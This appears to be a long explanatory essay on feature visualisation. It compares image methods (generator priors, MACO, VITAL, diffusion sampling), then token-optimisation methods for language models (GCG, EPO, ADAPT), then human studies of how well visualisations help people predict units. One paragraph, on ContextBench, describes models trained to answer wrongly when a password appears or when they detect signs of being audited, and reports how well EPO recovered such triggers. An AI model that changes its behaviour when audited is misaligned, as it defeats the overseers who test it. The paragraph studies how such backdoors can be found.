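An image generator, used as a learned prior, can also give varied images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, ran their search over the input of such a generator, a list of numbers called a code. Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs (ImageNet is the standard collection for training image classifiers) from the activations of one of CaffeNet's late layers. With both networks frozen, the search looks for the code y whose image most activates the unit:

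$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left( f(g(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \right)$$

Here g is the generator, f is the target and λ is 0.005. The program also keeps each entry of the code between 0 and three standard deviations of its values for real images. The gradient passes through the classifier to the image and then through the generator to the code.

The results looked far more realistic than earlier ones, although faces came out badly. This generator had no natural way of drawing random samples, but Nguyen and others later built a version that could be sampled, which gives many different images for one class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this worked very well for variety but was tricky to get right.

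As with any learned prior, it is hard to tell which parts of an image came from the classifier and which came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if an image made for a lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That inference holds when the search changes pixels directly, but a generator trained on photographs in which mowers and grass appear together may produce both from the same code, even if the unit doesn't respond to grass.

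Nguyen and colleagues' comparison between networks gives some reason to doubt their claim that the coherent layout of their images does not come from the generator. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network whose activations the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet, although both of those classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. We would expect this if image quality depends on the match between generator and classifier, though they also suggest that gradients may propagate poorly through deeper networks. They chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

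Newer versions use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts, and optimises the prompt so that the image activates chosen units.

### Why the 2017 recipe fails on larger networks

The 2017 recipe doesn't use generators, so its images depend only on the network under study and a few hand-made rules. On large modern networks, however, the images are often unreadable because of two faults with different causes.

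The first is noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Fel, Boissin and colleagues, used the 2017 Fourier method to make images for the classes of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each frequency. The images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images from the older networks LeNet and VGG did not have this excess. Fel and colleagues suggest that boosting the low frequencies is not enough in very deep networks, and they report that no number of random transformations fixes the problem. Their explanation fits the toy example of the two waves, in which the preconditioner delayed the high frequencies without limiting them, but they did not measure the cause of the excess.

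The second fault is that patterns repeat across the image. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions before it computes the class scores, so extra copies of a pattern raise the class scores just as they raise the channel target. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) notes that a repeated pattern produces many high activations in one channel, which is unusual for a real image.

Images made for vision transformers are noisy, even though Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that the predictions of these networks depend far less on high-frequency information than those of convolutional networks. A network may make little use of fine detail when it classifies photographs and still respond to fine patterns that no photograph contains, and an unconstrained search will find those patterns. With methods adapted to vision transformers, Ghiasi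 and colleagues saw the familiar progression from abstract patterns in early layers to objects in late ones. In transformers trained on images with captions, units responded to concepts more than to visual features.

Researchers still use such images for vision transformers. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a transformer that applies the same block of layers 12 times. The images for three selected neurons change from simple periodic textures to more structured patterns with successive applications. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes images for a transformer with random weights, a control that deserves wider use. Any pattern that also appears in these images comes from the architecture or the search, not from training.

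### MACO

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, deals with the noise by making it impossible. It fixes the strength of every wave, called its magnitude, and optimises only the positions of the waves' peaks, called their phases:

1. Compute the Fourier transforms of many ImageNet photographs and average the magnitude of each wave. The result, r, needs computing only once.
2. Combine r with the current phases φ and convert to pixels, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
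3. Crop a random part of the image, on average a quarter of it, enlarge the crop and add a little random noise.
4. Run the network, carry the target's gradient back to the phases, update them and return to step 2. The published setting is 256 steps.

Adjusting phase alone is enough to draw an image because edges form wherever waves of many frequencies line up. People also recognise objects mainly by phase. The program averages the pixel gradients over all the steps, then makes the regions that the search hardly changed transparent.

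Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other networks, which correctly classified between 82 and 97 percent of the MACO images made for a large ResNet, against 20 to 64 percent for the 2017 method. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs a class unit would respond to more strongly, while images from the 2017 method were not significantly better than no images.

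Because the magnitudes are fixed, the search can move fine detail around but can't add more of it than an average photograph has, so a unit that responds to dense fine texture will get an image with too little. The random crops and noise also lower the activation. Removing them raised the class score for one vision transformer from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs of the class. MACO is still in use. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the neurons that contribute most to a prediction.

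### VITAL

VITAL goes much further in the same direction. It searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real images, rather than maximising the unit's activation.

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random training images of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the small patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
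2. For each channel in the chosen layers, list the activations at all positions for every reference image, sort each list and average the sorted lists.
3. Sort the same channel's activations for the generated image. Its highest activation gets the highest reference value as its goal, its second highest gets the second, and so on.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences between activations and goals, with small penalties on total variation and on pixel size.

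Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations 5, 3, 4 and 2 in the generated image, and the averaged reference list is 4, 1, 0, 0. Matching the two lists by rank gives the positions targets of 4, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean squared difference is (1 + 9 + 9 + 4)/4 = 5.75. Almost all of that comes from the three positions where a real image would have little or no activation. VITAL discourages repetition in this way, and because only the ranking matters, the pattern can appear anywhere in the image.

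Reference images bring back the problem of the bird on the branch, because they also contain whatever tends to appear alongside the target. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit before sorting. It estimates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the target unit and works back through the layers, dividing the unit's activation among the inputs that contributed to it. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, but it should have little relevance to a unit that detects beaks.

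Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on five networks, with three images for each ImageNet class. Each cell in the table below gives results for the 2017 Fourier method, MACO and VITAL, in that order. Accuracy is the percentage of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class. FID measures how far the images' ResNet50 features are from those of real images, so lower is better. The last column is the percentage of images that CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, classifies correctly. CLIP classifies 65 to 71 percent of real photographs correctly.

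| Network | Accuracy (%) | FID | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 29.4 / 99.9 | 422 / 361 / 59 | 6.7 / 12.9 / 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1 / 66.1 / 100.0 | 454 / 370 / 89 | 2.8 / 7.2 / 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 9.2 / 99.9 | 410 / 419 / 79 | 4.9 / 9.3 / 58.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 44.3 / 99.8 | 448 / 372 / 128 | 1.7 / 3.9 / 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 24.9 / 89.6 | 332 / 281 / 174 | 10.3 / 17.5 / 56.0 |

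VITAL wins every comparison in the table, but by less than the paper claims when it says its FID scores are more than an order of magnitude better. With ResNet50 features throughout, MACO's FID is between 1.6 and 6.1 times VITAL's. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, reached 100 percent accuracy on ResNet50 and an FID of 36, better than VITAL's, but CLIP recognised only 30 percent of its images. It does not work on vision transformers or for hidden units. A class image takes VITAL about 40 seconds, MACO 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion one to three minutes. A hidden unit takes VITAL two to three minutes.

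In a user study, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for hidden units matched the reference patches, and described unlabelled images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most persuasive evidence, because participants had no label to guide them. The median similarity between description and true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The ratings of hidden units are less informative, because they measure how closely the images resemble the patches that VITAL had imitated.

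The gap was smaller in a second study, in which 42 people predicted how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For hidden units of ResNet50, they were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the 2017 method. Görgün and colleagues give no figure for people who saw no images, which matters because such people got 83 percent right in a pilot for the MACO study when the covering square often landed on the background.

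VITAL still struggles with complex scenes such as an ambulance, and some classes of ViT-L-32, including scorpion and water snake, are not clearly recognisable.

### What matching real images gives up

Researchers optimised an image instead of searching a dataset to separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. VITAL's class images have a serious weakness here because, in the standard setting, the search does not use the class unit. Instead, it matches the image in earlier layers to photographs of the class, chosen by label. If the zebra unit responded only to stripes, the image would still tend towards a whole zebra.

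Two of Görgün and colleagues' experiments support this. When they added relevance weighting to the class unit for agaric, a kind of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of its spores, whereas without the weighting it had included the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network. They also put images from outside the class among the references. With 20 of these, CLIP's accuracy on the results fell from 67 to 47 percent, although the network and the class unit had not changed. Good accuracy and FID scores are therefore weak evidence that the images explain the unit, since the scores mostly reflect how well the method copied its references.

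Even so, the older methods may not provide the benefit that VITAL gives up. For 90 hidden units of ResNet50, both the 2017 images and the MACO images activated the unit less, on average, than the 50 real images that activated it most. VITAL's images activated it slightly more. The older methods are meant to find the strongest possible input, and they failed to do so here, perhaps because of the constraints that make their images readable.

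In other settings, optimised images can produce stronger responses than real ones. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied optimisation to a model that predicts brain activity from images. Their images raised the predicted response of a face-selective region to about four times the level produced by a natural photograph of a face. They interpret the images as super-stimuli, which exaggerate whatever the model responds to, rather than as typical examples. Such images can show what a unit is sensitive to, but may reveal little about how it responds to ordinary inputs.

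Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a middle course. They look for a whole distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is the activation, the answer is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose 90 percent of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9 percent give 1 and 1 percent give 2. With β at about 2.3, each extra unit of activation makes an image ten times as likely, and the three groups end up with 32, 32 and 36 percent. Activation maximisation would show only the last group, and a dataset search with a threshold just below 1 would show mostly the middle one. Sampling from q gives varied images without a diversity term.

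Their method, EnergyDPS, samples images with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, computes the activation for that estimate and shifts the noisy image in the direction that would raise the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, a large image model. They tuned each method to reach similar activations, close to those of the four ImageNet images that activated each latent most. Four people scored sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts lose whatever a unit detects that words can't express.

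The raters did not score the four best ImageNet images, so the study can't show that the generated sets explain a latent better than a simple search would. As with the 2016 generator, it is unclear how much of each picture comes from the diffusion model's prior. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

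## Making text that strongly activates a unit in a language model

The image searches described so far change their input a little at a time, which is not possible with text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the smallest edit replaces one token with another. The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row per token, and the row gives a vector called the token's embedding. Backpropagation can compute a gradient for the embedding, so gradient ascent can change it, but the new vector will almost never match a row of the table, so no text would produce it.

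Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and pushed each mixture towards a single token. The resulting inputs activated units in small networks more strongly than text found by a simple search of a large corpus. A similar attempt on Google's language model BERT failed, and replacing optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens could leave the activation low. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes gradient ascent directly on BERT's input vectors, which produces a list of vectors rather than text.

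### Ranking swaps with a gradient

More recent methods work with whole tokens and use the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. Write a token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's row, so the lookup becomes a multiplication, which has a gradient. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for tokens a and b, and x is the embedding at some position in the prompt, the estimated effect of replacing a with b there is

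$$\Delta f \approx (w_b - w_a) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) introduced this estimate for changing single characters. It ranks every possible swap using one forward and one backward pass. A 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 600,000 possible swaps.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between one embedding and another, but embeddings can be far apart. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, (u, v), and the unit's activation is 4u − u² + v. The current token is at (0, 0), where the activation is 0 and the gradient is (4, 1).

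| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog | (5, 1) | 21 | −4 |
| dog | (2, 1) | 9 | 5 |
| log | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The token swap with the best estimated effect makes the result worse, so the program has to test candidate swaps by running the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position, builds a batch of prompts that each contain one swap from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them, keeps the best and repeats.

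GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and word fragments. This is the counterpart of the high-frequency noise in unregularised images, and the usual remedy for both is a penalty.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximises

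$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} H(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1})$$

Here f is the activation, and H is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model m gives to the next token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues measured a mean of 3.7 for 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of text, or a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. They treat anything below about 6, two standard deviations above the mean, as text the model might plausibly be given.

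The weight λ sets the price of unnatural text, and the right price depends on the unit and on how much nonsense the reader will put up with. Two of the prompts that EPO found for one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, illustrate the choice:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
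| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The order flips at a λ of about 0.66. Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps the best prompt for each. The user gets a range of prompts, from readable ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations, and chooses afterwards. Each round has three steps:

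1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the one-hot gradient of the whole objective and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
2. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest score, even if the same copy wins for several values.

Every 30 rounds, EPO discards all but one prompt, which helps the search escape a local maximum. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

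The neuron in the table responds to phrases that introduce examples, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". A researcher would have to scan a great deal of text to find these. The neuron responds even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. This interpretation holds only for activations above 5, because many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. The neuron is therefore polysemantic over much of its range. The result also depends heavily on the random starting point, with the highest activation varying from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs.

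### ADAPT

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) designed *ADAPT* around this sensitivity to the starting point. ADAPT first runs a beam search, which repeatedly lengthens many short prompts with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeps the 30 prompts that activate the latent most. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so a search that only added tokens to the end could finish with a trigger word repeated over and over. To avoid this, the beam search also inserts tokens in the middle.

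Three separate beam searches produce three groups of prompts. Each group has two slots reserved for its best prompts, however well the other groups do. The remaining slots go to the prompts that most improve on their own group's best. In EPO, by contrast, the descendants of one good prompt can fill all eight slots with minor variations on the same text.

At each step, ADAPT chooses at random between gradient-ranked swaps and swaps drawn from the language model's own predictions for that position. The second kind needs no backward pass, so ADAPT can afford to keep more prompts when it uses them. The weight of the fluency penalty grows during the run:

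$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum weight of 3 for the cross-entropy penalty. The weight starts close to 0, reaches 1.5 at step $t_{\text{mid}}$ and levels off near 3, and s sets how sharply it rises. The search can pass through gibberish early on because the weight is still low. Users can also set a cross-entropy threshold below which the penalty is zero.

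Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They took 81 latents from each of six layers, chosen to vary in three properties: how often a latent is active, how many different tokens activate it, and whether its activation is concentrated on one token or extends over a passage. They compared each optimised prompt with the real texts that most strongly activate the same latent, as listed on the website Neuronpedia. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top real text. The activation rank is the prompt's position when ranked with the top 15 real texts, from 1 if its activation is higher than all of theirs to 16 if it is higher than none.

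ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the latents, EPO on 78.6 percent, and BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84.0 percent. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. The comparison ignores fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because much of its search goes towards making the text fluent. EPO also ran for 50 rounds with six prompts, so it tried at most an eighth as many candidates as in Thompson and colleagues' own runs.

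### Why the older searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues' follow-up experiments are more informative than the win rates. They took prompts from GCG runs on 50 latents, tried new swaps, and checked how the gradient ranked the ones that raised the activation. Among swaps proposed by GCG's own procedure, improvements came almost evenly from the whole shortlist, although the largest were concentrated near the top. Many good swaps drawn from the model's predictions had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient therefore helps find the occasional large improvement but misses many ordinary ones.

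They then ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt on latents chosen to be difficult. The spread between the best and worst final activations was typically 20 percent of the highest activation on real text. Starting from text the model wrote beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases. Some latents are hard for any such method because they respond to a single token in the whole vocabulary, and testing nearby prompts reveals little about which one.

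A pattern that needs two tokens together is harder still. Thompson and colleagues note that when one word consists of two tokens, replacing either alone usually damages the prompt without raising the activation. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *ContextBench*, using models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever a password appeared. When EPO maximised the model's outputs, it recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of attempts and never recovered a longer one. When it instead maximised a direction that a linear probe had learned for a different trigger, a sign that the model was being audited, the prompts set off the wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases. Learning that direction required labelled examples of the trigger, so this method helps only someone who already knows what to look for.

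### Do the prompts need to be fluent?

In ADAPT's experiments, GCG beat EPO on most latents, but EPO beat GCG almost every time in ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to produce a chosen activation or behaviour. Its results for SAE latents come from 102 latents in Gemma 2 2B, which Graham and colleagues picked by hand to cover all 27 combinations of low, medium and high on three properties. Cardoso and colleagues later used the same properties in their own selection.

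| | ADAPT's comparison | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | best of six independent prompts | one prompt per start |
| EPO | six linked prompts, 50 rounds | eight linked prompts, 150 rounds |
| Outputs that count | all | cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |
| EPO beats GCG on | 36.8% of latents | 92.4% of latents |

Most of GCG's prompts fell outside ContextBench's fluency range, which explains part of the reversal. But EPO also had a higher average activation than GCG when Graham and colleagues counted every output, so the number of prompts each method could work on probably matters too. Neither result shows which algorithm is better at a given budget.

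Graham and colleagues also tried two additions to EPO. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to write variations on the current prompts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds and uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in text, to rewrite most of the rest. EPO-Inpainting did better than plain EPO on 60 percent of latents and worse on 37 percent, a modest gain with a wide margin of error. On average, the variants also reached several times the activation of the top real text, but those multiples are not very reliable, because one real text scored 35 on the same scale, where 1 should be the ceiling for real texts.

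A more fluent prompt is not necessarily easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered its activations and did not significantly change its ratings. ADAPT's prompts were rated clearly higher than those from either version of GCG. For GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645).

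This is decent evidence that a strongly activating prompt usually contains the right pattern, even when the rest of the prompt is nonsense. It is weaker evidence that someone could discover the pattern from the prompt, because the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top real texts before judging the prompts. A prompt that shows the pattern in another language also gets a 4 on the scale, although it could tell the reader something new.

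### Optimised text or a search through a corpus

The usual way to find out what a latent responds to is to run the model over a large body of text and read the passages that activate the latent most strongly. These passages can be misleading. For example, if a topic appears in the corpus only in English, they cannot show whether the latent responds to the topic or the language. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the top sentences for many BERT neurons formed a clear pattern within each dataset, but that the pattern differed between datasets.

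Optimised text has corrected some readings of this kind. For one latent in ContextBench, the top real texts suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another latent responded mostly to the number 1, but its Neuronpedia description was misleading. GPT-4o, working from that description and the top real texts, wrote prompts that missed the pattern. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) had labelled one latent of an earlier Gemma model "something is prohibited", until EPO produced prompts that were mostly about meetings.

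The fluency penalty brings back words that have little effect on the activation, though. In the prompt about programming a frequency, most of the words are probably there because the language model assigns them high probability, and only "for example" matters much to the neuron. Thompson and colleagues check this by trying 32 replacements for every token in a finished prompt and recording how far the activation falls. This check is worth copying. Shabalin and colleagues saw a different artefact. The fragment "shenan" appeared in a prompt for a latent that detects repetition, although nothing in it repeated. They suspect that the token's embedding happens to point along the latent's direction.

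At ordinary levels of fluency, optimisation may not find stronger inputs than a search of real text. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO produced much stronger activations when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when EPO prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. In ContextBench, EPO activated about 95 percent of latents more strongly than the top real texts did. However, ContextBench's cross-entropy limit of 9 allows much stranger prompts, and SAE latents may differ from random directions.

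One scan can also serve thousands of latents, whereas optimisation starts again for each one. At ADAPT's 80 seconds per latent, a single SAE with 16,384 latents would take one graphics processor about 15 days. Optimisation compares better for a newly found direction that no scan covers. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), for instance, describes a search for fluent prompts that steer a model away from traits such as sycophancy. Optimisation can also search for combinations that a corpus may not contain. When used to activate a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets together, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, the films' Iron Man.

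## Whether the images help people predict a unit

Cardoso and colleagues' raters judged whether each prompt showed a pattern they had just read about. People usually judge optimised images similarly, by looking at a picture and deciding whether it makes sense. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) instead gave people a task with a correct answer. They showed people images that represent a unit, then two new photographs, and asked which photograph activates the unit more.

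### The two-image test

In each trial the unit is one channel, with its activation averaged over all positions. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. The references are either real photographs or images optimised to maximise or minimise the activation. Between the two sides are two photographs, one from near the top of the channel's activations and one from near the bottom. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strong references and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The correct answer is the photograph that activates the channel more, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Participants don't need to know what a neural network is, because the instructions for lay people describe the strong references as a computer program's favourite images.

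Asking people to predict a unit's response can expose a mistake that asking them to rate its image would miss. The first optimised image for unit 143 looked like the top of a dog's head. Someone who thought the unit detected dog heads could rate that image as perfectly clear, but would wrongly predict that the unit wouldn't respond to a photograph of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

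People also disagree about how intuitive the images are. Before their main trials, Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitively the optimised images for three channels explained real photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had presented these channels as easy to interpret, but the ratings ranged widely and averaged near neutral. The same participants then used optimised images to predict activations well above chance, so an image can be informative even to someone who doesn't find it intuitive.

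### Photographs beat optimised images

The first experiment in Borowski and colleagues' study tested ten people who knew convolutional networks. They saw 45 channels of GoogLeNet, 36 chosen at random and nine hand-picked because they looked interpretable. The optimised images came from the 2017 recipe with its published settings. Participants were close to chance with no reference images, right 82 percent of the time with optimised images, and right 92 percent of the time with photographs. Assuming that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 percent of trials with optimised images and 84 percent with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident in their correct answers and reached them about 3.7 seconds faster.

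A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. Participants predicted better with photographs than with optimised images in every arrangement, and extra references helped them more when the references were photographs. The 13 lay participants did about as well as the ten experts. The team later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, as a check for the study of covered photographs described below.

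| Test on GoogLeNet | People | Channels | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, 1 strong reference | 23 | 80 | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% |

The score for optimised images varies more than the score for photographs. It was 82 percent in one test and 65 percent in a nearly identical one. I would not read much into any single figure for optimised images, but the ranking is the same in every test.

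In the first experiment, people predicted hand-picked channels slightly better than random ones, but the difference was not significant. This is some reassurance that published galleries are not wildly unrepresentative, though an experiment with nine hand-picked channels and ten people could not have detected a small difference.

### Causes and correlates

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on. The two-image test hardly tests this, because the reference and test photographs share correlates, which participants can use to choose correctly. Suppose a unit detects feathers, and a participant who sees nine birds wrongly concludes that it detects beaks. They will still choose a photograph of a bird over one of a lorry. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly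 want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair for prediction, but someone who wants to know what would happen if the beak disappeared needs a different test.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square covering part of it. The square has the average colour of the pixels it hides. In one copy the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least. Participants had to say which copy activates the channel more. Someone who thinks the channel responds to a branch, when it actually responds to a bird in the same photograph, should choose wrongly.

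The study covered 18 channels, two from each of nine layers. Fifty online participants took each of five versions of the test, which differed only in the reference images. Accuracy was 68 percent with optimised images, and 66 or 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Participants who saw no reference images got 60 percent, and only this group differed significantly from the others.

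Simple rules matched or exceeded even the 60 percent. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63 percent, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of pixels. Reference images of any kind therefore raised accuracy only three to five points above what a participant could get from a rule of thumb.

The test may be too crude to detect any causal advantage that optimised images have. The square covers about 16 percent of the picture, so it can hide a bird's whole head but not the beak or the eye alone. The two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, which leaves little room for any kind of image to improve scores. Accuracy also rose when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that the two activations were nearly equal in many trials.

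In the two-image test, online participants did 19 points better with photographs than with optimised images, but that lead disappeared in the covered-photograph test. This is a hint in favour of the optimised images, because we would expect it if part of the photographs' lead came from correlates. However, any lead will shrink in a test where everybody scores between 60 and 70 percent. Showing optimised images and photographs together gained nothing here over showing either kind alone, although looking at both is sensible advice. Görgün and colleagues later used covered photographs in their own test of VITAL.

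### Nine networks instead of one

All of these results concern GoogLeNet, the network used to develop the 2017 recipe. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-image test on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study tested 84 random units per network, with 30 people answering for each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the checks for attention and understanding.

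With photographs as references, people predicted correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Photographs helped more than optimised images in all seven networks tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave much better optimised images than the ordinary ResNet-50, as earlier work had predicted, but photographs were still far more helpful for it.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test optimised images for the two vision transformers. They found that the 2017 method gave incoherent images for these models. They also declined to use Ghiasi and colleagues' method because one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image, which in their view amounts to a random search. Removing that step made the images unintelligible again.

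Neither a network's size nor its training data made its units easier to predict, and none of the eight newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. The team tested only enough units to detect gaps of about ten percentage points between networks, so smaller differences could exist, and researchers later found some using the automated score.

### What a good score leaves out

The same study's most damaging result for both kinds of image came from harder versions of the test. The standard version uses the photographs that activate a unit most and least. For two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with captions, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but used less extreme test photographs, starting with the 99th percentile. A photograph there still activates the unit more than 99% of others do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance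 with optimised images. A unit's score on the standard version did little to predict how far it would drop on the harder ones.

The headline figures of 80 or 90 percent measure how well people predict a unit's response to only a tiny fraction of its inputs.

Units that respond to several things are a separate problem because they can score well on the test. Unit 55's strongest photographs would include cats, foxes and the fronts of cars. A participant shown a new photograph of a car only needs to notice that one of the nine references is also a car, so they can be right every time without realising that the unit has no single meaning. If all nine references happen to be cats, the participant has to guess about the car, and the unit's score falls because of which photographs were chosen as references.

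Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether units with several meanings could explain why people's predictions collapse on harder photographs. They found that a unit's activations form one smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the easy and hard photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. I don't think that follows, because if cats and cars activate a unit over similar ranges, their two humps merge into one.

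The study also relies on the assumption that features line up with single units. Superposition gives us reason to doubt this, although the same test would work for any direction in activation space. We also can't tell from a correct answer what the participant relied on. When Borowski and colleagues looked through their trials afterwards, they were often surprised that people had chosen correctly.

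### Replacing the people with a similarity score

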